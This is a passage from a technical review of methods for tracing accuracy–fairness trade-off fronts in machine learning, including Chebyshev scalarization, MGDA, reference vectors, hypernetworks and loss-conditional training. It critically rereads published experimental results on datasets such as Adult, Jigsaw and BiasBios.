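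(1/τ) × log(e^(τa) + e^(τb)).

This nearly equals the larger of a and b when τ is large, and ranks classifiers almost as a weighted sum would when τ is small. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 10, B scores 0.38 and the other two score 0.50, so B still wins. With τ = 1, B scores 1.00 and the others score 0.97, so B loses and the dent is out of reach again.

Wei and Niethammer tested the original, unsmoothed rule on three tasks: Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, Adult with race, and reoffending prediction, also with race. Their disparity loss, which came from causal inference, compares the two groups' average activations in the network's second-to-last layer, giving most weight to kinds of people who are about equally common in both groups. For each task they trained 1,500 networks, using 15 weights on each of 100 train-test splits. Each network took about 30 minutes to train, so one machine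 would have needed about a month per task.

They compared the results with 1,500 networks from adversarial training. After pooling the splits and discarding dominated networks, they had these numbers left:

| Method | Adult, gender | Adult, race | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, disparity loss on one layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, disparity loss on all hidden layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
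| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

This is weak evidence for the Chebyshev rule. The experiment included no weighted sum of the same two losses, so the advantage could come from the disparity loss. The counts also use the causal measure that the Chebyshev networks were trained to reduce and the adversarial ones were not. By Wei and Niethammer's description, the adversarial classifiers were trained for only roughly 230 gradient steps on Adult, compared with about 8,000 for the Chebyshev networks. A count of undominated networks is also a poor measure of quality, since one excellent network could dominate all 44.

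Even with the Chebyshev rule, at least 94 percent of the networks in each pool were dominated. Wei and Niethammer attribute this mainly to imperfect training, which no scoring rule can fix. They also found that many different weights produced nearly identical networks.

### Steering by gradients

The Chebyshev rule changes the objective, while another family of methods keeps the two losses separate and computes an update direction at each training step. The basic version is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and others later adapted to neural networks.

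Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of its prediction loss is (4, 0) while the gradient of its disparity loss is (−1, 1). A weighted sum with λ = 1 has gradient (3, 1), so gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, the prediction loss falls by about 0.12, but the disparity loss rises by about 0.02 because the prediction loss has the larger gradient.

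MGDA considers every weighted average of the two gradients, which together form the line segment between them, and takes the shortest vector on it. With more than two losses, the segment becomes the convex hull of the gradients. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) has an example with three losses on Adult, where *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) treats the gaps in true and false positive rates as separate losses next to cross-entropy. With two losses there is a simple formula. If p is the prediction gradient and d the disparity gradient, the weight on p is

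α = (d − p)·d / ‖p − d‖²,

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Here α = 6/26, or about 0.23, and the shortest vector is (0.15, 0.77). A step of 0.01 against it lowers both losses by about 0.006. This holds in general: the shortest vector never points in a direction that makes either loss worse, provided the step is small enough. If its length is zero, no direction improves both losses and training stops. Mathematicians call such a point Pareto stationary. It may be on the front, or it may only be a place where no small change helps.

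MGDA amounts to a weighted sum whose λ changes at every step. In the example, the weights of 0.23 and 0.77 correspond to λ = 3.3. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that all the gradient-steering methods in their software library, *LibMOON*, have this form and differ only in how they calculate the next weights.

MGDA can stop inside a dent because its weights on the two losses change. With a fixed λ, a point in a dent has a higher weighted sum than the points on either side of it along the front, so ordinary training moves away from it. MGDA moves only when both losses can fall, so it stays there. For the same reason, the engineer can't choose where it ends up. It stops at the first stationary point it reaches, which depends on the starting parameters, and it can never move along the front because that would raise one of the losses. *LibMOON* lists its results as "random solutions".

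Liu and Vicente make use of this randomness to cover the front. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with five random sets of parameters.
2. From each set, make two or three separate runs of a few MGDA steps. Each run uses different random batches of data, so the runs end in different places.
3. Pool all the results and delete the dominated ones. Thin out regions where many points crowd together.
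4. Repeat from the surviving points until there are 1,500 of them or a run has reached 1,000 steps.

On Adult, with logistic regression and gender as the sensitive attribute, removing almost all of the demographic parity gap lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points along the resulting front. Over 40 datasets, half synthetic and half drawn from Adult, a sweep over limits on disparity found slightly better individual points than the method did, but the method spread its points more evenly and took less computing time per undominated point. Both losses were convex in these tests, so the front was convex too, and the method's advantage was limited to coverage and computing time.

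Their test of equal opportunity on COMPAS used a non-convex disparity loss, and the sweep over limits found no reasonable trade-offs there. The most accurate classifier from their own method wrongly flagged 35 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 17.5 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. At the fair end of the front, the rates were 28 and 23 percent. This five-point gap, measured on the training data, remained even though the surrogate was zero.

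### Adding a reference vector

An engineer can choose where training ends by setting a reference vector, a target ratio of the disparity loss to the prediction loss. With the vector (1, 3), the target disparity loss is one third of the prediction loss. On a plot of the two losses, each reference vector is a line from the origin, and the goal is the point where that line meets the front.

Pareto multi-task learning (2019) uses several reference vectors to divide the plot into sectors and searches for one model in each. Exact Pareto search (2020) targets the point where the line along a reference vector meets the trade-off curve, and lets a loss rise temporarily if that brings the ratio of the losses closer to the target. With an ideal point of zero, the Chebyshev rule targets the same point, since its two weighted terms are equal exactly on that line, but it doesn't need a separate gradient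 for each loss.

Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, show why adding the target ratio to MGDA as a third loss is not enough. The third loss measures the distance from the line. If training starts close to the line, it may reach the line long before it reaches the front. The third loss is then at its minimum, so no step can improve all three losses, and training stops with a dominated model. If training starts far from the line, it may reach the front at a point off the line and stop there.

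They avoid both problems by changing which losses they minimize. When the model is on the line, they ignore the third loss until the other two have improved. When the model is stuck on the front, they minimize only the third loss, which moves the model along the front but increases one of the other losses. The models produced along the way also serve as points on the front.

A reference vector is no easier to interpret than λ, because it also depends on the scales of the two losses. For example, the vector (1, 1) does not mean that accuracy and fairness matter equally.

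### Controllable Pareto Trade-off

*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted reference vectors to text classifiers. Its disparity loss targets equalized odds. For each true label, it compares each group's average predicted probability with the overall average and adds up the differences.

As with Adult, small groups make this loss noisy. One of their datasets, Jigsaw, consists of online comments labeled as toxic or not, with four racial subgroups. Only 183 of about 19,000 training comments belong to the Asian subgroup and have a positive label. A random batch of 128 comments therefore contains none of them about 29 percent of the time. Du and colleagues address this by replacing each gradient with a moving average:

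average gradient = β × previous average + (1 − β) × current gradient.

A group that is missing from one batch still affects the step through earlier batches.

Du and colleagues also prune the gradients. MGDA chooses its direction from inner products between gradients, and they argue that noise from thousands of unimportant parameters can dominate these products. At each step, they zero the gradient entries for parameters that are small compared with the average parameter.

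Each training step then takes one of two forms, depending on how far the current loss ratio is from the target. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two losses' shares of their total and the shares in the reference vector. For example, if the vector is (1, 3), the disparity loss should make up 25 percent of the total. If the disparity loss is currently 0.3 and the other loss is 0.6, the disparity loss makes up 33 percent, and the divergence is 0.017.

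- If the divergence is above 0.002, training is in the correction stage and reduces only the loss that is too large for the target ratio. In the example this is the disparity loss, and correction continues until its share is below about 28 percent.
- Otherwise, training uses MGDA on three losses: disparity, prediction error and the divergence itself.

Du and colleagues tested the method on Jigsaw and on BiasBios, a set of short biographies. The BiasBios classifier predicts which of five medical occupations a person has, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used six reference vectors and four random seeds. On the training losses, their models followed the six vectors closely. MGDA gave almost the same model from every starting point, and Pareto multi-task learning gave models in only two regions of the plot. Exact Pareto search did not follow the vectors that favored fairness.

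The moving average needs careful tuning, though, because in practice β acts as a second preference weight. With the vector fixed at (1, 1) and β at 0.80 for the prediction gradient, raising β for the disparity gradient from 0.80 to 0.88 moved the model noticeably towards fairness. Of the values tried, only the middle one, 0.85, came close to the target.

### Reading the test results

Following a reference vector is useful only if the models are good. Du and colleagues report the test accuracy and disparity values for the vector (1, 1), but only the differences from those values for the other five vectors. Adding the differences back makes the methods comparable. Disparity here is the sum, in percentage points, of gaps in true and false positive rates over all groups, so it is larger than the equalized odds figures in earlier sections. Each cell shows accuracy, then disparity.

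| Setting | Jigsaw, weighted sum | Jigsaw, new method | BiasBios, weighted sum | BiasBios, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 74.83 / 7.40 | 73.20 / 7.86 | 91.23 / 9.32 | 88.02 / 7.85 |
| (3, 2) | 74.42 / 6.70 | 72.53 / 5.28 | 91.20 / 8.90 | 86.97 / 7.75 |
| (1, 1) | 74.35 / 5.86 | 72.09 / 3.47 | 91.09 / 8.68 | 85.31 / 7.84 |
| (2, 3) | 74.20 / 5.13 | 71.39 / 2.81 | 90.94 / 7.89 | 83.44 / 7.47 |
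| (1, 2) | 74.05 / 5.14 | 70.78 / 2.58 | 90.82 / 7.57 | 81.04 / 6.95 |
| (1, 3) | 50.80 / 0.11 | 69.80 / 2.55 | 90.63 / 7.38 | 75.78 / 4.25 |

On Jigsaw, the weighted sum's accuracy falls from 74 to 51 percent between its last two settings. The two labels are almost equally common, so the last model is no better than guessing. The new method produces four models between these two, with disparities of 2.5 to 3.5 and accuracies of about 70 to 72 percent. The weighted sum dominates the new method's other two models.

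The test figures suggest that the gap is not a dent. If the bank mixed the weighted sum's (2, 3) and (1, 3) models to bring disparity down to 3.47, the mixture's accuracy would be about 66 percent, well below the 72 percent that the new method achieves at that disparity. The new model is therefore on the better side of the line between those two models, unlike B in the earlier example. For every λ between about 1.3 and 6.3, its measured error plus λ times its measured disparity is lower than for either of them. The weighted sum may have missed this region because Du and colleagues tried only six weights, or because training collapsed at the last one. There could still be a dent in the training losses, and the obvious check would have been to try a few more weights between the last two settings.

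The moving average does not clearly help on Jigsaw's test data either. Without it, the method reached 71.55 percent accuracy and a disparity of 1.74 at (1, 1), a result that dominates three of the full method's four models in the gap. Du and colleagues do not report the spread across the four seeds, so differences of this size may be noise.

On BiasBios, the new method did worse. The weighted sum's (1, 3) model, with 90.63 percent accuracy and a disparity of 7.38, dominates four of the new method's six models. Randomized mixing beats a fifth, at (1, 2). A classifier that followed the weighted sum's (1, 3) model 94 percent of the time and otherwise guessed "physician", the most common occupation, would match the fifth model's disparity of 6.95 with about 87 percent accuracy instead of 81. Only the new method's (1, 3) model reaches a trade-off that the weighted sum does not, but it gives up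 15 points of accuracy.

Pareto multi-task learning did best on this dataset, although changing the reference vector hardly changed its results. With the vector (2, 1), it had 91.12 percent accuracy and a disparity of 7.55, dominating three of the weighted sum's six models. With (2, 3), it had 90.30 percent accuracy and a disparity of 6.86, dominating five of the new method's six models. So steering may improve slightly on a coarse sweep of weights, even when it gives the engineer little control.

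Du and colleagues nevertheless report a higher hypervolume for their method, at 0.73 on Jigsaw and 0.54 on BiasBios, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the weighted sum. Hypervolume measures the area that a front dominates. These scores differ so much from the table because they use cross-entropy and the disparity loss on the test data, while the table uses accuracy and actual gaps in decisions. An accurate model can have a high cross-entropy if it is very confident in its few mistakes. That might matter to someone who acts on the model's probabilities, but the table is the better basis for choosing a model if its decisions are what count.

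The two kinds of measurement also give conflicting results for exact Pareto search. Du and colleagues conclude from the test losses that it overfits when the reference vector favors accuracy. But on Jigsaw with the reference vector (2, 1), it had 73.94 percent accuracy and a disparity of 4.92, which dominates the result of their own model at that vector.

A small case study shows how accuracy fell as fairness improved. Du and colleagues sampled ten men and ten women from each occupation in BiasBios, and repeated this three times. With the vector (2, 1), the classifier correctly classified 50 percent of male surgeons and 40 percent of female surgeons. With (1, 2), it correctly classified 10 percent of each, so the gap closed because the results got worse for both groups. For physicians, the gap narrowed because the rate for men rose from 80 to 90 percent, while the rate for women stayed at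 100 percent.

### Evolutionary search

Gradient methods need smooth losses, so they depend on surrogates. La Cava (2023), in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, avoids this by searching over the weights of training examples, which the reductions algorithm also adjusts. The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm:

1. Create 100 different sets of example weights.
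2. Train an ordinary classifier with each set, and measure its error and disparity.
3. Keep the sets whose classifiers are undominated or nearly so, with a preference for those in sparse parts of the front.
4. Combine and randomly alter the survivors to produce new sets, and repeat until time runs out.

The algorithm never adds error and disparity together, so it can keep a classifier like B as long as no other classifier dominates it. It can also use any measure of disparity, smooth or not.

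La Cava used this freedom to handle many overlapping groups. Adult had 78 groups, defined by combinations of age, race and sex, and a dataset on crime in US communities had 1,563. To measure a classifier's disparity, La Cava took the difference between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied it by the group's share of the data, and used the largest result. A second set of runs used false negative rates.

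Giving each person their own weight means searching over 1,010 numbers on the Adult sample. La Cava therefore also tried a meta-model, a small formula that calculates each person's weight from their sensitive attributes. Its simplest version has eight parameters on Adult. He also expected it to give better fronts, because it cannot single out individuals, but the improvement was not significant.

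The experiments compared evolutionary search with GerryFair, a method that handles overlapping groups and is related to the reductions algorithm. GerryFair was trained with 100 values of its trade-off parameter, and both methods had an hour per run. Over 20 random splits of four datasets, evolutionary search had a higher median hypervolume in every case except boosted decision trees on the smallest dataset. The overall difference was statistically significant for both logistic regression and boosted trees.

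These results may not carry over to larger problems. The datasets had between 395 and 2,020 people, GerryFair was the only competing method, and some models that were undominated in training were dominated on the test data. Each generation also requires training up to 100 new classifiers. This takes little computing time for logistic regression on a thousand people, but Taufiq and colleagues needed 100 minutes per network, and at that rate a generation of 100 would take about a week.

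### Whether steering beats a tuned weighted sum

Researchers have tested gradient steering much more thoroughly in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. Most of the evidence there favors the weighted sum.

Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into two languages at once. They compared a sweep of fixed weights with MGDA and four other methods that adjust the balance during training, and tuned the learning rate for all of them. For French and Chinese, every method reached a point on the front that the fixed weights had already traced. In most adaptive runs, the weights barely changed during training, so these methods behaved much like a weighted sum with an arbitrary λ. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a fixed weighting of about 0.3 to 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages, and no adaptive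 method matched it.

They attribute many of the gains reported earlier to poor tuning of the weighted sum. Experimenters often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as it did between random seeds. Repeating an experiment with new seeds would therefore not reveal that one method had a luckier set of learning rates.

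*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) went further and used no tuned weights. Adding the task losses, with ordinary regularization, matched or beat the specialized methods. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with many attributes to predict, equal weights averaged 90.9 percent accuracy and MGDA averaged 90.2 percent. The smooth Chebyshev rule did about as well as equal weights.

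Steering also takes more computation, because each loss needs its own gradient. In the translation experiments, MGDA ran 4.8 training steps per second and the weighted sum ran 11.5. When Xin and colleagues used the same computing time to train a network four times as deep with a weighted sum, the whole front improved. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that gradient-based methods use much more memory, so it identifies memory as the main bottleneck for large models.

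Celik and colleagues report the opposite result for a different kind of method. They train one network on randomly sampled weights and say it outperforms both ordinary training and specialized multi-task methods. The network takes the weights as an input, so it does not need a separate gradient for each loss.

Multi-task results may not transfer fully to fairness. Two translation tasks can help each other, whereas accuracy and demographic parity conflict whenever base rates differ and the predictor is good enough. A stronger conflict leaves more room for dents, but the fairness experiments have not shown that dents cause real losses. Wei and Niethammer did not test a weighted sum, Liu and Vicente compared their method with limits on disparity, and Du and colleagues tried only six weights. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured, one MGDA run takes as long as 2.4 fixed-weight runs. An engineer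 who finds a gap in a front would therefore do better to try a few intermediate weights first, and then a limit on disparity, which can reach points inside a dent if there is one.

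## Training one model that covers every weight

A sweep over 40 preference weights takes 40 training runs, although runs with similar weights solve nearly the same problem. Dosovitskiy (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, made this point about image compression, where engineers often trained a separate network for each balance between file size and picture quality. A weight-conditioned model replaces all those runs with one. It takes λ as an input alongside the usual features, and training repeats four steps:

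1. Draw a random λ.
2. Give the model this λ and a batch of people, and compute their scores.
3. Calculate cross-entropy plus λ times the disparity loss, using the same λ.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the total, then start again with a new λ.

After training, the user sets λ and immediately gets the corresponding classifier. Measuring 1,000 settings takes 1,000 rounds of prediction but no further training.

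This works only if the model receives λ as an input. If the random λ appeared only in the loss, the average loss over many steps would be cross-entropy plus the average λ times the disparity loss, and training would produce a single classifier suited to that average λ.

Dosovitskiy draws new weights for every training example, which suits losses computed on one image at a time. A disparity loss compares group averages, so everyone in the comparison must be scored at the same λ. Drawing one λ per batch ensures this. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) does so for a different problem, datasets in which one class is rare.

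### Scaling and shifting features

Loss-conditional training comes from Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, in *You Only Train Once*, and Taufiq and colleagues adapted it to fairness. The training objective is

minimize over θ: the average over λ of [cross-entropy(θ, λ) + λ × disparity loss(θ, λ)],

where θ stands for the parameters of the one model.

Simply adding λ as an input can be too weak. In a logistic regression, changing λ would raise or lower every applicant's score by the same amount before the sigmoid. The bank could approve more or fewer people but would still rank them in the same order.

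Loss-conditional training instead uses λ to change features inside the network. Small auxiliary networks take λ as input and output a scale σ and a shift μ for each hidden feature z, which becomes σ(λ) × z + μ(λ). Suppose one hidden feature summarizes an applicant's neighborhood, with an average of 0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Lowering the scale from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.4 to 0.1. The auxiliary networks can learn to lower the scale as λ rises, so the classifier relies less on neighborhood when fairness counts for more.

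If the network is large enough, the single model is guaranteed in theory to perform as well as separately trained ones. The average loss over λ is lowest when the loss at each λ is as low as possible, and a large enough network can achieve that at every λ at once. With a smaller network, lowering the loss at some λ can raise it at others. Suppose the best scale for the neighborhood feature is 1 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 1 and 0.1 at λ = 2, but the auxiliary network can only produce a straight line. If the loss grows with the squared distance from the best scale, training produces scales of 0.88, 0.43 and −0.02. The classifier for λ = 0 is then less accurate than it could be, and the one for λ = 1 relies too much on neighborhood.

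Taufiq and colleagues concede that the capacity assumption is hard to verify, so they compared the single model with ordinary networks. They estimated 12 fronts, covering demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds on four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, Jigsaw and CelebA). For each front, they trained two ordinary networks, each at a randomly chosen weight. On ten fronts, neither network beat the single model's trade-off. The exceptions were demographic parity and equalized odds on Adult. Two random weights per front are a limited check, since both could miss a part of the front where the single model is weak.

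The single model trained in about 105 minutes, compared with nearly 67 hours for 40 separate networks. Its fronts were also smoother than those from separate training, which varied a lot at high accuracy on Jigsaw. This smoothness isn't evidence that the fronts are correct, because neighboring settings share almost all their parameters, so an unlucky run can shift a whole stretch of the curve without a visible bump. It is still worth repeating the training with different seeds, and five repetitions would take under nine hours. Taufiq and colleagues also use the single model to build confidence intervals for the front.

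### Generating the whole classifier

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, give λ more influence by letting it determine every parameter of the classifier. They use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes a preference vector such as (0.25, 0.75), which gives the prediction loss a weight of 0.25 and the disparity loss a weight of 0.75, equivalent to λ = 3. The resulting classifier makes predictions in the usual way. Training passes the classifier's gradient back to the hypernetwork and adjusts only the hypernetwork's parameters.

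The model can be trained with either of two rules. The first minimizes the weighted sum of the losses, so it may miss points in a dent in the trade-off curve. The second follows exact Pareto search and treats the preference vector as a target ratio between the losses. It can reach points in a dent, but it has to solve an extra small optimization problem at each step.

The fairness experiments used three losses: one for prediction, one for the gap in false positive rates and one for the gap in false negative rates. The datasets were Adult, Default (credit card customers) and Bank (a telemarketing campaign). Each older method trained ten models, one per preference vector. The table gives hypervolume first, then uniformity, which measures how closely the losses match the requested ratio and is 1 for a perfect match.

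| Method | Adult | Default | Bank | Minutes on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ten models | 0.628 / 0.109 | 0.522 / 0.069 | 0.704 / 0.215 | 9.0 |
| Pareto multi-task learning, ten models | 0.614 / 0.458 | 0.548 / 0.471 | 0.638 / 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Exact Pareto search, ten models | 0.608 / 0.734 | 0.537 / 0.533 | 0.713 / 0.881 | 15.5 |
| Hypernetwork, weighted sum | 0.658 / 0.289 | 0.551 / 0.108 | 0.730 / 0.615 | 1.1 |
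| Hypernetwork, exact search | 0.648 / 0.701 | 0.548 / 0.359 | 0.748 / 0.821 | 1.8 |

A hypernetwork had the highest hypervolume on every dataset. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Navon and colleagues chose the hypernetwork's settings by hypervolume on validation data, the same measure reported in the table. To save time, they tuned each older method on a single preference vector and chose the settings with the best uniformity. On Default, the hypernetwork's lead over Pareto multi-task learning was only 0.003, and different settings could easily reverse it.

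A hypernetwork can also produce more than ten points, and extra points tend to raise hypervolume. Navon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the preference vectors from the older methods, and the hypernetwork still did better in many cases. They attribute this to sharing parameters across preferences, which may act as regularization.

They say their method is 10 to 50 times faster. The table shows a smaller speedup for the weighted sum, about 8 times, from 9.0 minutes to 1.1. The speedup depends mostly on how many models the hypernetwork replaces. On Adult, one hypernetwork run takes about 1.2 times as long as one ordinary run, so replacing n models makes training about n/1.2 times faster. A speedup of 50 times would require about 60 models. In an image task with only five separate models, the speedup was just under 4 times.

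A simple hypernetwork is also much larger than the classifier it produces. The one in the fairness experiments had 25 units in its last hidden layer, so it needed about 25 parameters for each classifier parameter. Navon and colleagues used a width of 100 for images, at which a standard image network with 11.4 million parameters would require a hypernetwork with more than a billion. They avoid this by generating the network in pieces and reusing the same matrices for many of them. On an image task, this method matched or beat separately trained networks while using about one fiftieth as many trainable parameters.

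### Mixing two sets of parameters

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, need no auxiliary network. They store two complete sets of parameters for the same classifier, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and mix them:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and also serves as the preference weight λ. If a parameter is 0.8 in ω₁ and 0.2 in ω₂, it is 0.65 at α = 0.25. The mixtures form a straight line between ω₁ and ω₂.

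Training the two ends separately and mixing them afterwards does not work well. When Han and colleagues tried it, the error rate was high around α = 0.5. Two good networks can arrange their internal features quite differently, so averaging them produces nonsense. Han and colleagues therefore train the whole line at once. For each batch they draw α uniformly, mix the parameters, and minimize

cross-entropy + α × gap in mean scores + β × (squared cosine similarity of ω₁ and ω₂).

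The last term keeps the two sets apart, because α would have no effect if they became identical. The squared cosine is 1 when the sets point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so minimizing it pushes them towards a right angle.

Each batch requires only one gradient, taken at the mixed parameters. At α = 0.25, ω₁ receives 75 percent of it and ω₂ receives 25 percent. Sharing one gradient keeps computation low, but it means neither end trains purely on its own goal. Averaged over all values of α, the disparity loss counts one third as much as cross-entropy in updates to ω₁ and two thirds as much in updates to ω₂. The line can still have an excellent classifier at each end if the network is flexible enough, which is again the capacity assumption.

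The experiments covered Adult, CelebA, Jigsaw comments, an older and larger census dataset, and newer census data on income and employment. The sensitive attribute was gender, race or age, depending on the dataset. For comparison, Han and colleagues trained 20 ordinary models with weights from 0.05 to 1. The single model's front matched theirs in most cases and was sometimes better. This held for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

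On Adult, the older census and CelebA, part of the line beat ordinary training on both accuracy and disparity. Han and colleagues credit this to the richer set of parameters. On Adult, though, they trained for only two passes through the data in batches of 512, which is at most 191 steps. An ordinary classifier may not have finished learning by then, and a longer run could have removed the advantage.

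The method needs twice the memory and, on average, 36 percent more training time:

| Dataset | One ordinary model (seconds) | You Only Debias Once (seconds) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.58 | 38% |
| Older census | 3.78 | 4.99 | 32% |
| Newer census, income | 3.93 | 6.09 | 55% |
| Newer census, employment | 3.53 | 4.25 | 20% |

According to the paper's abstract, covering 100 trade-offs on the employment data takes 3.53 seconds instead of 425. The two times per model appear to be swapped. In the table, the single model takes 4.25 seconds and an ordinary model takes 3.53, so 100 ordinary models take 353 seconds and the method is about 83 times faster, not 120.

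Once a bank has chosen α, it can compute the mixture, keep that one set of parameters and delete the other two, so the deployed classifier needs no extra memory. Deleting them also prevents anyone from later resetting α to 0, a risk that Han and colleagues raise for regions that regulate fairness.

The engineer still has to choose the range of weights before training. Han and colleagues multiplied the disparity loss by a constant A, so that α = 1 corresponded to λ = A. On the census income data, A = 1 worked best. Raising it towards 5 extended the front to lower disparities but reduced accuracy overall. On Jigsaw, values of 2 or more worked better. If the engineer chooses a poor range, each new range they try takes one more training run.

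### Equal accuracy in detecting toxic speech

Classifiers that flag offensive posts often make more mistakes on posts in African American English. Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Fairly Accurate*, tried to equalize accuracy between dialects, a goal that differs from all three fairness measures used so far. They used a separate classifier to guess the dialect of each of their 24,783 tweets.

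About 97 percent of the tweets in African American English were labeled toxic, compared with 75 percent of the others. A classifier could therefore reach about 97 percent accuracy in that dialect by flagging everything. To discourage this, the fairness loss gives extra weight to errors on the rarer label within each dialect. It then squares the difference between the two dialects' losses. Kovatchev and colleagues traded this loss off against overall cross-entropy with Navon's hypernetwork and, separately, with SUHNPF, another neural method for approximating a Pareto front.

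The two fronts differed visibly. Kovatchev and colleagues blame the exact Pareto search inside the hypernetwork, which they say guarantees optimal results only for convex losses, and they used SUHNPF for their main results. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the results were:

| Goal | Overall accuracy | Other tweets | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 92.03 | 94.27 | 88.13 | 6.14 |
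| Equal weight on both | 91.76 | 92.42 | 90.62 | 1.80 |
| Equal accuracy only | 91.50 | 91.54 | 91.45 | 0.09 |

Nearly the whole gap closed, while overall accuracy fell by half a point. These seem to be training results, because the false positive rates given with the first row are reported elsewhere in the paper as training figures. On test data, the false positive rate fell from 13.3 to 8.8 percent for tweets in African American English and rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for other tweets. The improvement is less certain than it looks because the dataset has only 302 harmless tweets in African American English. A 20 percent test set contains about 60 of them, of which the classifier wrongly flagged roughly five instead of eight.

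Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, again used hypernetworks, with a similar loss now called group accuracy parity. They tested the method on two datasets with three kinds of network and three fairness losses, and report better fairness with less computation. The datasets contained 114,000 posts in total, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI*. Gupta and colleagues argue that people often do not know which trade-off they want until they see how a system performs at several settings, and showing those settings takes little computation with a weight-conditioned model.

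### A separate preference for each client

In federated learning, several organizations, called clients, train a model together without pooling their data. Each client computes updates on its own records and sends the updates to a server, which averages them. Clients may want different trade-offs, and one client may want several.

*PraFFL* (Ye, 2024) splits the classifier in two. The clients share the early layers, which turn raw data into features. Each client generates the last layers with a private hypernetwork, so the server has no access to the client's preferences. In every round, a client first trains the shared layers for accuracy, with its hypernetwork set to equal weights. It then trains the hypernetwork on randomly drawn preferences, using the Chebyshev rule so that the method can reach dents in the trade-off curve.

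PraFFL had a higher hypervolume than five older federated methods on all four datasets. On Adult, for example, it scored 1.01 and the best older method scored 0.95. But Ye measured PraFFL at 1,001 preferences, while each older method had been trained for a single trade-off. A thousand points can easily have a higher hypervolume than one point, even if that one point is better than the nearest of the thousand.

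On Adult, PraFFL's fairest model had an error rate of 28.5 percent and a demographic parity gap of 1.3 points. FedFB, one of the older methods, dominated it with an error rate of 24.2 percent and no gap. PraFFL's model was also less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. FedFB dominated the fair end of COMPAS too, but by less than the variation between runs.

PraFFL was also slow. On Adult, three runs took 4,593 minutes in total, compared with 1,080 for FedFB. A client that wants only two or three trade-offs would therefore save time by training FedFB once for each, provided FedFB can reach them.

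Averaging the clients' hypernetworks into one shared hypernetwork can also work poorly when there are many clients. In *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Ye and Tang (2025) averaged PraFFL's hypernetworks and measured the resulting front on the combined data. The hypervolume was 0.81 with 10 clients, 0.58 with 100 and 0.62 with 300. With their new method, HetPFL, it was about 0.81 in all three cases. HetPFL trains another network that sets how much each client's hypernetwork counts at each preference, so a client whose model is good at the fair end of the front has more influence there. This reduces privacy somewhat, because clients must send the server their hypernetworks and the hidden features of their data.

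### Which weights to draw during training

A weight-conditioned model learns most about the weights sampled most often. If weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only 5 percent of batches have a weight below 0.05, and another 5 percent have one above 0.95. In Han's training on Adult, this is about ten batches at each end. Batches with other weights update the same parameters, but towards other trade-offs.

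Navon and colleagues draw preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.2, which produces mostly lopsided ones. With two losses, about 58 percent of draws give one loss less than 5 percent of the weight, compared with 10 percent of uniform draws. This leaves fewer batches for the middle of the front, where many users are likely to want their classifier.

HetPFL adjusts the distribution of preferences during training. It measures a preference's value by how much hypervolume the front would lose without that preference's model, and draws valuable preferences more often. In the earlier example of a dent, with the bank's classifiers A, B and C, removing B would reduce the hypervolume by 0.0016, the area of a rectangle 0.02 wide in error and 0.08 high in disparity. A preference that gives nearly the same model as its neighbor adds almost no hypervolume, so HetPFL draws it less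 often.

Across the four datasets, this raised the average hypervolume on clients' own data by 0.003 to 0.030 compared with PraFFL. On COMPAS, however, the front had two separate pieces, about 3 percentage points apart in error and disparity. HetPFL's single-peaked distribution favored the ends of the front over the middle.

Such breaks are awkward for weight-conditioned models in general. With a weighted sum, the best classifier can change abruptly, as it did for the bank from A to C at λ = 1/3. The parameters of a weight-conditioned model change continuously with λ, so near the jump they have to pass through values between those of A and C, which may not make a good classifier.

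More capacity should help with uneven training as well as with compromises between weights. Han and colleagues varied α on CelebA with six image networks of different sizes. The results of the two smallest fluctuated noticeably as α changed, while those of the larger ones moved smoothly along the trade-off. This fits the capacity assumption, but it doesn't show that each point is as good as a separately trained model.

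### Reading the dial

As in a sweep, equal steps in λ seldom change disparity by equal amounts, so a user who assumes they do will stop adjusting λ too early or too late.

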